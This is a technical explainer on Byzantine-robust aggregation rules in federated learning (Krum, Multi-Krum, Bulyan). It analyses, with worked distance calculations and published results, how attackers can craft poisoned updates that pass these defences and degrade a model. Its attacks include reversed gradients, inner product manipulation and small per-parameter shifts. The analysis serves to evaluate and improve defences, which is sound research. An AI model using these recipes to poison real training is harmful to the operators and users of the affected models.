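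The proof uses a case in which the malicious participants send nothing. The server then receives exactly n − f updates, all honest, so there is only one possible geometric median and the radius is zero. Krum outputs one of the updates, which usually isn't the geometric median. For example, if three honest updates are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, their geometric median is the centre, but Krum outputs a corner. Dividing the distance between Krum's output and the geometric median by the zero radius makes the ratio infinite, although Krum has chosen an honest update and done no worse than any single participant.

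Cambus and colleagues extend the result to Multi-Krum, arguing that it gives the same output as Krum in this case. Multi-Krum averages several updates, so its output generally differs from Krum's, but that average usually differs from the geometric median too. The theorem is useful to someone who specifically wants the geometric median. It doesn't contradict the finite values of κ, which compare Krum's error with the variance of the honest updates.

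### If the operator misjudges f

All these bounds assume that the operator's setting for the number of malicious participants, f̂, is at least as high as the actual number, f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (October 2025) shows that if f̂ is lower than f, a rule that is robust to f̂ malicious participants can still have an arbitrarily large error. The proof uses the trimmed mean, which in this case averages in the malicious values it hasn't discarded.

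Krum can also fail against the barycentre attack, which it was designed to stop, if f̂ is set too low. Suppose there are nine participants, enough for f̂ = 3, but the operator sets f̂ = 0. Six honest participants send the earlier five values and a second 1.0, and three attackers send −1, −11 and −11. Each score then covers seven neighbours. An honest update has only five honest neighbours, so its score must include one of the −11s. The best honest score is 140.65, while −1 scores 124.67 and wins. With f̂ = 3, Krum would have chosen 0.9. The attackers can move the output as far as they like by moving all three of their values farther out, and the same construction works whenever f̂ is at least three too low.

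Setting f̂ too high does less harm. For f̂ ≥ f, the paper proves that Krum's coefficient is at most 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). With 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, raising f̂ from 12 to 24 increases this bound from 8.7 to 15.6. Some of the harm is unavoidable, because any rule robust to f̂ malicious participants has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 51 participants, a rule robust to 12 malicious ones has a coefficient of at least 12/39, or 0.31, even if nobody is malicious.

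In the paper's experiments, which use the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, setting f̂ too low reduced accuracy much more than setting it too high when the data were spread almost evenly. With four participants sending random noise, accuracy was 25.7% with f̂ = 3, 75.8% with f̂ = 4 and 74.0% with f̂ = 7. With no attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. When the data were spread very unevenly, the same change lowered it by 22 points, from 65.6% to 43.4%. An operator whose participants hold similar data can therefore guess high and lose little accuracy. The experiments don't show how large these losses would be for Krum.

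### How much error the guarantee allows

In the million-parameter model, the honest variance is about 100. With 51 participants and f = 12, Krum's squared error is bounded by 8.4 times that variance, which allows a squared error of about 840, or a distance of 29. For Multi-Krum the distance is 23. If the gradient is 5 units long, an output within either distance can point in the opposite direction without violating the guarantee.

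The actual worst case may be milder. The lower bound of 1.8 corresponds to a distance of about 13, and it comes from honest updates that form two separate groups, which independent noise around one gradient would not produce. But even an error of 10 units, which is as large as honest noise and only 0.01 per parameter, can do harm, because attackers can push in the same direction every round, as close attacks do. Honest noise of that size largely cancels out over many rounds because its direction changes each time.

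The allowance is proportional to the variance of the honest updates, so making those updates more alike leaves attackers less room. Batches 100 times as large would cut the distance of 29 to 2.9, and momentum has a similar effect.

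## Why are Gaussian noise and flipped gradients caught, and when does a flipped gradient pass?

The bounds on Krum's error cover every vector an attacker could send, but the attacks in published tests have mostly been much cruder than the worst case. In a Gaussian attack, malicious participants send random vectors with a large standard deviation. In a sign-flipping attack, they send a gradient multiplied by a negative number, so a server that follows it raises the loss. Krum reliably rejects large Gaussian noise. A flipped gradient can pass if it is short enough and the attackers all send the same one, and passing gets easier as training goes on.

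### Distances in an idealised model

The distances in Krum's score are easy to calculate for a specific attack. The calculation below is idealised and is not a published result. It assumes that all participants draw from the same data, so an honest update is $V_i = g + e_i$, where the noise vectors $e_i$ are independent, average to zero and have mean squared length dσ². As before, the mean squared distance between two honest updates is then 2dσ², because g cancels and both noise vectors remain.

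If a malicious participant sends a fixed vector B, the difference from an honest update consists of g − B and a single noise vector:

$$\mathbb{E}\|V_i-B\|^2 = d\sigma^2+\|B-g\|^2 .$$

If B carries independent noise of its own, the mean squared length of that noise comes on top.

To keep the numbers simple, let dσ² = 1 and ‖g‖² = 1, so that the gradient is exactly as long as the typical honest noise. (In the earlier million-parameter model, both would be 10 units long.)

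| Vector sent | Mean squared distance to an honest update |
|---|---|
| Another honest update | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Zero-mean noise, ten times as large as σ | 1 + 1 + 100 = 102 |
| The participant's own gradient, flipped | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| The common vector −g | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The 4 in the last two rows is the squared length of 2g, the gap between g and −g. A participant that flips its own gradient also flips its noise, so its squared distance is one unit larger than if it sent −g exactly.

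These are averages, but in a large model the distances hardly vary, because each is the sum of many small independent terms. With a million parameters and Gaussian noise, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. A vector whose squared distance from the honest updates is 5 or 6 therefore stands out, even though it may look unremarkable in any single coordinate. With ten parameters, the standard deviation would be about 0.9, and Krum could easily mistake such a vector for an honest update.

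### Why a cluster of colluders usually loses

Colluders can send identical vectors, which are at distance zero from each other, but there are too few colluders to fill the list of neighbours in Krum's score.

With 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, and f set to 12, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. An honest update has 38 other honest updates at a squared distance of about 2, so its score is about 37 × 2 = 74. A malicious update has only 11 other malicious updates, so its score must also include 26 honest ones. If all 12 attackers send the same vector, at squared distance D from the honest updates, each of them scores 26D. Krum selects that vector only if 26D is less than 74, so D has to be below 74/26, or about 2.85.

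If all the attackers send the same vector −g, it is at a squared distance of 5 from the honest updates and scores 26 × 5 = 130, so Krum rejects it. If each attacker flips its own gradient instead, the attackers' vectors are at 2 from each other and 6 from the honest updates, and each scores 11 × 2 + 26 × 6 = 178. Independent Gaussian noise scores far worse. Two noise vectors are at 200 from each other but 102 from an honest update, so the 37 nearest neighbors of each are all honest and it scores 37 × 102 = 3,774.

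If D is below 2, the honest updates begin to count malicious ones among their own neighbours and their scores drop under 74. The malicious scores drop faster, though, so the threshold stays the same. For general n and f, with f attackers, identical malicious vectors win if

$$D \;<\; \frac{2(n-f-2)}{n-2f-1}\,d\sigma^2 .$$

For 51 participants, the right-hand side is 2 with one attacker, 2.85 with 12, 5.8 with 20 and 25 with 24, the largest number Krum permits. So −g, at a distance of 5, fails with 12 attackers but would pass with 20. As the number of attackers approaches half of the participants, each malicious update needs fewer honest neighbours, and with 24 attackers it needs only two.

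### What tests of crude attacks found

In the 2017 NIPS version of their paper, Blanchard and colleagues tested averaging and Krum against attackers that sent either Gaussian vectors or an estimate of the gradient, reversed and multiplied by a large factor. Averaging failed and Krum did not, as expected from the distances between the vectors.

The experiments were small. One NIPS reviewer pointed out that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 examples and the spam dataset only 4,601, so neither needs many machines for training. Another asked why honest participants used mini-batches of only three examples, and suggested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 as a more realistic next step. Such small batches make honest gradients very noisy, which should make an attack easier to hide, but the attackers' vectors were so long that the noise made no difference. A reversed gradient of ordinary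 length would have been a much harder test.

The same reviewer criticised how the paper measured the error Krum adds when nobody attacks. The paper compared errors at round 500, when, even with batches of 100, training had used only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. That count is right for Krum, which uses one participant's batch per round, but averaging would have used everyone's. A noisy update also does the least harm early in training, when the gradient is still large. In the model above, Krum's output has squared noise of 1, compared with about 0.02 for the average of 51 honest updates. The gap in error would therefore probably be different near convergence, and the reviewer asked for a second plot there.

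Later tests used more extreme forms of the two attacks. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), 6 of 20 participants sent Gaussian vectors with a standard deviation of 200. In a separate experiment, they sent the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Under the second attack, Krum learned more slowly than the other robust rules but reached the same accuracy. *Phocas* (2018) used the same two attacks and also found that Krum was somewhat slower under both, while Multi-Krum was close to the best rule.

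With σ = 0.01, as in the million-parameter example, a standard deviation of 200 is 20,000 times the honest noise, and the squared distance is about 400 million times the honest spread. A working implementation of Krum will almost certainly pass such a test, so passing it is little evidence of how Krum handles smaller attacks.

Krum can't filter out the bit-flip attack in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, a crude attack that corrupts part of every participant's gradient. Krum outputs one of the vectors it receives, so its output is partly corrupted too. A coordinate-wise rule can still work if only a few participants have a bad value for each parameter.

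#### Flipping one's own gradient

Sign-flipping attacks have no standard scaling factor. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which trains an intrusion detector across ten sites, a malicious site multiplies its update by −4. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses both −2 and −10.

In the idealised model, Krum catches all of these. If a participant multiplies its own gradient by −c, its squared distance from an honest update is

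$$(1+c)^2\|g\|^2+(1+c^2)\,d\sigma^2 ,$$

and two such attackers are 2c²dσ² apart. When c is 1 or more, neither distance can be below 2dσ², the distance between honest updates, however short the gradient is. The attackers' scores are then never lower than the honest ones, apart from chance. At c = 1 the advantage of the honest updates does vanish as the gradient approaches zero, and Krum would then choose a malicious update about as often as chance would.

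Mitra and colleagues trained a model to predict how long aircraft engines will last, using simulated NASA sensor data split among four operators. With plain averaging, a scaled-gradient attack drove the model's root-mean-square error to about 84 with every random seed. If Krum chooses an honest update in every round, the malicious update never enters the model, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker's scaling factor was −2 or −10.

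In the same experiments, Krum was the only one of the four tested rules that withstood two coordinated attackers among the four operators. This is surprising, because Mitra and colleagues ran Krum with f = 1. With four participants, each score then counts only the distance to the nearest neighbour, so two attackers sending the same vector would both score zero and Krum would select one of them. Presumably their vectors differed, as they would if, for example, each attacker scaled its own noisy gradient by −10, which would put the two vectors much farther apart than two honest ones. "Coordinated" can evidently mean something weaker than the collusion that Krum's theory allows for.

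#### Rejecting attackers doesn't guarantee good accuracy

A rule can reject every attacker and still train a poor model. In *FedReason* (2026), which uses a language model to decide how much weight each update gets, 3 of 10 participants flipped their updates. Accuracy stayed at chance with plain averaging and reached between 51% and 57% with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, although Krum gave the attackers no weight.

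When the attackers swapped labels instead, plain averaging, which is no defence, reached 78.9% accuracy and Krum only 52.7%, about as low as Krum's accuracy under sign flipping. The participants' data differed in these experiments, and Krum follows one participant per round, so it loses most of what the others could contribute. Its low accuracy under sign flipping is therefore probably due more to Krum itself than to the attack.

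Rankings of the robust rules also depend on how many seeds an experiment uses. Results from a single seed are credible evidence that Krum resists these attacks, because the distances explain why it does and averaging usually fails by a wide margin, but they are not enough to show that one robust rule is better than another. If a rule's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, two runs of it would typically be about 14 points apart, so a rule might rank first only because one run went well.

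Testing more settings with the same seed helps only partly. A rule that wins in many unrelated settings is unlikely to have won by luck, but settings that share a seed may also share a starting model and a division of the data, so the same luck could affect all of them. Mitra and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier studies of federated learning for aircraft engines and related uses, none of which reports how its results vary over three or more seeds.

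### How a flipped gradient gets through

Attackers do better if they agree on one vector. Suppose all 12 send −εg, a reversed gradient multiplied by some positive number ε. Its squared distance from an honest update is dσ² + (1 + ε)²‖g‖², and the threshold of 2.85 becomes

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\|g\| \;<\; 1.36\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma .$$

The attackers can satisfy this condition by choosing a small ε or by waiting until the gradient is short. The table again uses dσ² = 1, with 51 participants and 12 attackers.

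| Common vector | Squared distance if ‖g‖² = 1 | Squared distance if ‖g‖² = 0.1 | Passes when ‖g‖ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.36 |
| −0.1g | 2.21 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| −g | 5 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| −4g | 26 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| −10g | 122 | 13.1 | 0.12 |

When the gradient is as long as the noise, −0.1g already passes but −g does not. By the time ‖g‖² has fallen to 0.1, and the gradient is about a third as long as the typical noise, −g passes easily. Each attacker then scores 36.4 and each honest update 66.8, because the malicious updates are closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other.

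The flipped gradient −g can pass even though it points the wrong way, because in a model with many parameters, most of the distance between two honest updates comes from noise in directions unrelated to g. Leaving out this noise reduces the squared distance from −g to an honest update by one unit, while reversing the gradient adds 4‖g‖², which is only 0.4 when ‖g‖² is 0.1.

For the same reason, a lone attacker can succeed. With f = 1, the threshold is 2, and −g passes when ‖g‖ is below 0.5. The attacker needs a good estimate of g, which it can get on identical data by using a larger batch. If it uses ten times as many examples as an honest participant, its vector has a tenth of the squared noise, and the limit falls only from 0.5 to 0.47. The 12 attackers can likewise average their own gradients and all send the negative of that average, which lowers their limit from 0.68 to 0.66. They can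 do this without seeing the honest participants' gradients. Sharing gradients before flipping them is a small change, but it lets the attack eventually succeed against Krum, which resists it throughout training when each attacker flips only its own gradient.

#### Participants that send nothing

The first row of the table implies that a crash can stall training. If 12 of the 51 machines crash, the server substitutes a zero vector for each missing update, and Krum selects one of these identical vectors whenever the gradient is shorter than 1.36 times the typical noise. The model then doesn't move, so the gradient stays the same and Krum selects zero again every round while the 12 machines are down. A server can avoid this by leaving absent machines out of the count. The stall doesn't contradict Krum's original guarantee, which covers only gradients many times longer than the noise.

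#### How much harm the attack does

If Krum picks −g round after round, the server's updates increase the loss. This usually makes the gradient grow again, and once ‖g‖ exceeds 0.68, Krum goes back to choosing honest updates. Attackers who keep sending −g would then stall training near that gradient norm rather than wreck the model.

With −0.1g, each harmful step is a tenth as long, but the attack works up to a gradient length of 1.24, so it can hold the model at an earlier and worse stage of training. Attackers who know the rule could also adjust ε during training. In real networks, gradients sometimes get shorter as the loss rises, so this is only a rough guide.

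### Inner product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) generalizes the small reversed gradient into an attack called inner product manipulation. A small step against the server's output F lowers the loss if the inner product ⟨g, F⟩ with the true gradient g is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The attack aims to make the inner product negative while keeping F close to g, which is possible when g is short.

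#### The theorem for Krum

Their theorem covers the smallest number of participants that Krum allows for a given f, which is n = 2f + 3. Let $\bar v$ be the mean of the honest updates. All f attackers send $-\varepsilon\bar v$, and the theorem has four conditions:

1. No honest update is farther from $\bar v$ than the length of $\bar v$ itself.
2. Any two honest updates are at least some distance β apart.
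3. The attackers choose ε small enough that $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ is at most β.
4. The number of honest updates, n − f, is greater than $2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2+2$.

Krum then outputs $-\varepsilon\bar v$. Its expected value is −εg, which has a negative inner product with g.

The proof shows that a malicious update scores lower than any honest one. A malicious update has n − f − 2 neighbours, of which f − 1 are identical copies at distance zero, so only two are honest. The first condition puts each of those two at most $(2+\varepsilon)\|\bar v\|$ away, so the malicious score is at most $2(2+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar v\|^2$. Every neighbour of an honest update is at least $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ away. For honest neighbours, this follows from the second and third conditions. For malicious neighbours, it follows from the first, which keeps all honest updates inside a ball that reaches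 only as far as the origin, while the malicious vector lies $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ beyond the origin. An honest score is therefore at least $(n-f-2)\,\varepsilon^2\|\bar v\|^2$, which the fourth condition makes larger than the malicious score.

The fourth condition requires many more participants when ε is small. It requires 21 honest and 18 malicious participants for ε = 1, but 885 and 882 for ε = 0.1. Xie and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the distance model is consistent with this. With n = 2f + 3, the threshold for D is (n − f − 2)dσ², which is already 12 times the honest spread with 25 participants.

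The first condition also fits poorly with their explanation of the attack. They argue that it works because the gradient approaches zero as training converges, while the noise remains. But the condition requires the honest noise to be no longer than $\bar v$, which stops being true as the gradient shrinks. The theorem therefore covers the earlier phase of training, when the attack is harder. The later phase, when the attack is easier, needs other arguments.

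#### An example with one parameter

Their example for Krum has nine participants. Six honest ones send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the update at 0. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, and the server steps in the wrong direction.

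In the earlier example with seven participants, Krum would not have selected any negative value. The honest updates were 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. If both attackers had sent a value just below zero, each would have scored at least 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30, compared with 0.09 for the winner. The mean in that example is more than four times as large as the spread of the honest values. In the example with nine participants, it is about 1.2 times as large, so an honest participant can send a value right next to the attackers'.

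#### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, 25 participants and batches of 50. After training had made some progress, they replaced 11 randomly selected honest gradients in each round with −ε times the mean of the other 14. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

Krum failed when ε was small and at ε = 1, but it did not fail at ε = 10. The distance model can be applied to the same set-up if it accounts for the noise that remains in a mean of 14 updates. The middle column below gives the model's predicted limit on the gradient's length, as a multiple of the typical noise.

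| ε | Attack passes when ‖g‖ is below | Krum in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | Failed |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | Failed |
| 1 | 1.6 | Failed |
| 10 | 0.14 | Held |

The results are consistent with these limits. With batches of 50, it is quite plausible that the gradient was shorter than 1.6 times the noise but never fell to 0.14 times. Xie and colleagues did not report the ratio, though, so the results don't confirm the limits.

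The table also shows why the 2017 experiments missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tested a reversed gradient, but Xie and colleagues point out that it was scaled to a large length, which corresponds to a large ε. Lengthening the vector strengthens the attack against averaging but makes it fail against Krum. The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, is vulnerable to large reversed vectors, because the attackers only need to place all their values on the far side of the honest ones. An operator who tests both rules with a single value of ε could therefore wrongly conclude that either one is safe, depending on the value.

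These results come from a setting close to ideal for the attackers, who make up 11 of the 25 participants, the most Krum permits, and see every honest gradient. With only 5 attackers, the distance model's threshold falls from 12 to 2.57, and −0.1g passes only when the gradient is shorter than about 1.14 times the noise, instead of 3.0 times. Seeing the honest gradients matters less, since attackers can estimate their mean from the same data.

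#### Whether the definition of robustness was wrong

Xie and colleagues conclude more broadly that the field needs a new definition of robustness. They argue that existing guarantees only bound the distance between the output and the true gradient, and propose requiring that ⟨g, 𝔼F⟩ be non-negative.

This is a fair criticism of some rules, but Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already requires this inner product to be strictly positive. The attack exposes a weakness in their theorem's other requirement, that the gradient be much longer than the noise. With 25 participants, 11 of them malicious, it must be about 59 times as long (the factor η). *Fall of Empires* also notes that this requirement is less likely to hold the better training converges, and states that the earlier theorems are not wrong. The new definition would therefore have changed little for Krum, but checking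 how long gradients are in practice would have revealed the weakness.

### Making the noise smaller

The limit on ‖g‖ is a multiple of the noise in the honest gradients, so the obvious defence is to reduce that noise with larger batches. But lowering the limit tenfold takes batches 100 times as large.

Momentum takes less computation, because it reuses gradients that participants have already computed. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* tests it on MNIST with 7 of 15 participants malicious, under four attacks that include sign flipping and inner product manipulation (called "empire" in the paper). A coefficient β controls how far back each participant's running average of gradients reaches. Raising β from 0 (no momentum) to 0.999 improved accuracy for all six rules that meet the paper's robustness criterion, including the Multi-Krum variant with one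 more neighbour. Momentum did not reliably help two other rules that do not meet the criterion.

The distance model suggests why β had to be so high. With 7 attackers among 15 and that variant of the score, a malicious update needs only one honest neighbour, and the threshold for D is 14 times the honest spread. At β = 0.999, the running average covers about a thousand steps and reduces the length of the noise vector by a factor of about 45, if the gradient barely changes over those steps. Early in training the gradient does change, so the average lags behind it, and the paper notes that such a large β requires more training steps.

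The gradient keeps shrinking as training continues, so a reversed gradient will eventually pass even with momentum. By then, the model is at a much flatter point of the loss than it would have reached without momentum, so the attackers cannot push it back as far.

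## How can an update lie close to the honest ones and still do damage?

Krum's score depends only on the total distance between updates, so an attacker can choose how to divide that distance among the parameters. The attacker can put all of it into one parameter and change it by a very large amount, or change every parameter by an amount that looks like ordinary noise. Researchers have defeated Krum with both methods.

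Under the distance model, if 12 of 51 participants are attackers and all submit the same malicious vector, Krum selects it when its squared distance from the honest updates is below 2.85dσ². Noise in the honest updates accounts for dσ² of that, and the remaining 1.85dσ² lets the vector lie up to 1.36 · √d·σ from the true gradient g. The table gives this limit for the million-parameter model with σ = 0.01, assuming the attackers know g.

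| Attackers among 51 | Largest distance from g | All in one parameter | Spread over all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000σ | 1.0σ each |
| 12 | 13.6 | 1,360σ | 1.36σ each |
| 20 | 21.9 | 2,190σ | 2.19σ each |
| 24 | 49 | 4,900σ | 4.9σ each |

### The whole budget in one parameter

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, point out that a small difference in every parameter can produce the same Euclidean distance as a large difference in a single parameter. Honest updates differ slightly in every parameter, so the distance between them is proportional to √d, where d is the number of parameters. An attacker who matches the honest updates everywhere else can therefore put a difference of that size into one parameter.

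In the attack described by El Mhamdi and colleagues, every malicious participant sends the mean of the honest updates with an amount γ added to one parameter. The attackers estimate the largest γ at which the rule still selects their vector. For Krum with the minimum number of participants, n = 2f + 3, the paper estimates that this γ grows in proportion to √f·√d·σ, where σ is the spread of a single parameter. The distance model agrees, since its threshold for n = 2f + 3 is (f + 1)dσ², which allows a γ of about √f·√d·σ. The factor √f arises because the malicious vectors are identical and so lower each other's scores.

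In the million-parameter model, 1,360σ is 13.6, while an honest update is typically off by 0.01 per parameter. If the server's step size is 0.1, the attacked parameter moves by 1.36 in one round, and most weights in a neural network are much smaller than that. If that parameter is the bias of one output class, the model may soon assign nearly every image to that class, or stop assigning any to it. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that such jumps push the model into regions that normal training rarely visits. Training can still converge there, as Krum's theorem guarantees, but the resulting model is useless.

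As with a reversed gradient, the attackers can work from an estimate of g based on their own data.

#### What the experiments found

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Krum on MNIST with 27 attackers among 57 participants and a network of about 80,000 parameters. They stopped the attack after 50 rounds, but the model did not recover in the remaining 950. On CIFAR-10, with 18 attackers among 39 participants and a million parameters, the attack continued throughout and Krum's accuracy was 33% lower after 1,000 rounds. Choosing the medoid, the update with the smallest total distance to all the others, failed to produce a useful model.

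A third rule kept its accuracy on both datasets. It averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, which becomes impractical with many participants. The comparison was uneven, though, because this rule was tested with 5 attackers among 11 participants and with larger batches (256 images, compared with 83 for Krum on MNIST). Under the distance model, these two differences made the attackers' margin on MNIST about nine times smaller.

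With 9 attackers among 39 participants, Krum still failed on MNIST at an initial step size of 1. At an initial step size of 0.2, it withstood the attack, but training was slower than it needed to be. We would expect this if the damage depends on how far the parameter moves, which is γ times the step size.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also claim that a single malicious participant is enough. They did not test this in these experiments, where attackers always made up at least 23% of the participants. The claim is plausible for Krum, because the distance model still allows a lone attacker a deviation of 1,000σ, but Krum would select a single attacker's vector less reliably than one of 12 identical ones.

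### Bulyan

A different distance measure would not solve the problem. If the server compared updates only by their largest disagreement in any parameter, an attacker could move every parameter by that amount at no extra cost. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead proposed a second check on each parameter. Their rule, Bulyan, is named after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It has two stages:

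1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a selection set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With 51 participants and f = 12, the first stage selects 27 updates, and the second averages the three values closest to the median for each parameter. A malicious update with one huge value may get through the first stage, but the second stage discards that value because it is far from the median. The update's other values can still be included in the averages.

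Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants, so it tolerates malicious participants only up to slightly under a quarter of the total, fewer than Krum does. The running example has seven participants, but f = 2 would require 11. The first stage can select all f malicious updates, and the second stage works only if most of the selected updates are honest even then.

The 2018 description of Bulyan seems to call for slightly too many selections. The last run of Krum has only 2f + 1 updates to choose from, two fewer than Krum requires. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) stop at n − 2f − 2 selections in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, which leaves exactly enough updates for the last run. With 51 participants and f = 12, Bulyan then selects 25 updates and outputs their plain median for each parameter.

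#### The claimed margin

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each parameter of Bulyan's output is, on average, within a distance of order σ/√d of the honest values. Their σ measures the noise of a whole update, which is √d times the σ used here for a single parameter. In our notation, the margin is therefore a small multiple of σ, compared with 1,360σ for Krum.

Most of the selected updates are honest, so the median is either an honest value or lies between two honest values. The server averages the values closest to the median, and each is at least as close to it as some honest value the server left out.

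The proof divides the noise of the whole update by √d to get the noise of one parameter. This is valid only if all parameters are equally noisy. In a real network, some are much noisier than others, and attackers have more room to shift the noisier ones, though only in proportion to each parameter's own noise.

In the experiments with 9 attackers among 39 participants, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without attackers, it slowed training only slightly once batches contained 24 images on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10. Bulyan takes on the order of n²d operations, like Krum, because the server can reuse the distances between updates.

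However, an attacker has this margin of about σ in every parameter at once. Shifting each of a million parameters by that much moves the update by about 1,000σ in total, which is as far as the typical honest update lies from g.

### A small shift in every parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, use exactly this freedom. For each parameter j, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and they all send

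$$B_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

with the same z for every parameter. If every $\sigma_j$ equals σ and the estimate of the mean is exact, B lies z·√d·σ from g. Its mean squared distance from an honest update is then

$$d\sigma^2 + z^2 d\sigma^2 = (1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2 .$$

The squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ². If z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so Krum can select it even when there is only one attacker. Each honest update contains its own noise, which the attackers replace with a deliberate shift that adds less distance.

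The seven-participant example shows the effect with one parameter. The honest values are still 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, but the two attackers now send 0.75.

| Update | Three nearest others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (each of two) | 0.75, 0.7, 0.9 | **0.025** |
| 0.7 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.055 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.75 | 0.0825 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
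| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |

Krum outputs 0.75, which is about 1.2 standard deviations below the honest mean of 1.02 (the honest standard deviation is 0.23). No distance test could reject 0.75 without also rejecting the honest value of 0.7, which is farther from the mean.

#### Why a shift of this size does harm

In this example, the server still steps in the right direction, but not far enough. In a large model, the gradient of a single parameter is often smaller than its noise, so a shift of σ can reverse the step for that parameter.

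The shift also has the same direction in every round, while honest noise changes direction. In the million-parameter model with z = 1, the shift and the noise are each 10 units long per round. Over 100 rounds, before multiplying by the step size, the noise adds up to about 10 · √100 = 100 units and the shift to 1,000. The honest gradients eventually counteract this drift, but the attackers copy them too and add the shift on top of any correction.

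Baruch and colleagues measured how much accuracy such shifts cost by applying them to all participants' values, with no defence on the server.

| Shift in every parameter | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation is enough to cut accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to CIFAR-10 being the harder task, where honest participants disagree more about the right direction, so each standard deviation is larger relative to the gradient.

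#### Choosing z

Baruch and colleagues derived their limit on z from the trimmed mean. To make their value the median, the attackers need enough honest values beyond it to complete a majority. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, they need two such values. If honest values follow a normal distribution, two of 50 should lie beyond about 1.75σ, so the largest usable z is about 1.75.

Baruch and colleagues used 51 participants in their main experiments. On MNIST, 12 were malicious and z was 1.5. The same calculation for 12 attackers gives a limit of only about 0.6, because they now need 14 honest values beyond their own. The z used against the trimmed mean was therefore above the attack's own limit. Their argument for the larger value applies to Bulyan, where malicious updates can make up almost half of the selection set.

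A shift of 1.5σ also exceeds the distance model's limit for Krum, 1.36σ, but Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious update anyway. The model assumes that noise is independent across parameters. In real networks it probably isn't, so some honest updates are displaced by chance in the attackers' direction. A malicious update's score includes only the 26 nearest of the 39 honest updates, so these displaced updates make it more likely to be selected. If a fifth of the honest variance lay along the attackers' direction, a shift of 1.5σ would barely pass in the model too.

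#### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues made 20% of the participants malicious and set z to 1. The first version of their paper gives the loss of accuracy under each rule, relative to the 59.6% that the model reached without an attack. The third column converts these losses into accuracy. The second column, which is not from the paper, estimates how much of the attackers' 1σ shift reaches the model, assuming normally distributed noise and ten attackers whose updates all pass the Krum stage.

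| Rule | Estimated shift | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.2σ | 43% | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 33% | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 29% | 52% |
| Krum | 1σ | 20% | 66% |

Accuracy with Krum was 20%, almost the same as the 20.9% that remained when every participant shifted its values by 1σ. Krum apparently chose a malicious update in nearly every round, so ten attackers did about as much harm as 51 would have. Even with 5% of the participants malicious, accuracy with Krum fell by a third.

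The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues state in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that fewer than 25% of participants can cut accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That is a much larger effect on MNIST than in the first version, where accuracy was still 77.8% even with all participants shifting by 1.5σ.

### Why plain averaging did best

Averaging dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the participants shift their values by 1σ, the average moves by 0.2σ. On MNIST, with 24% of participants malicious and a shift of 1.5σ (z = 1.5), the average moves by 0.36σ. Krum outputs a single participant's vector, so when it chooses a malicious one, the model receives the whole shift.

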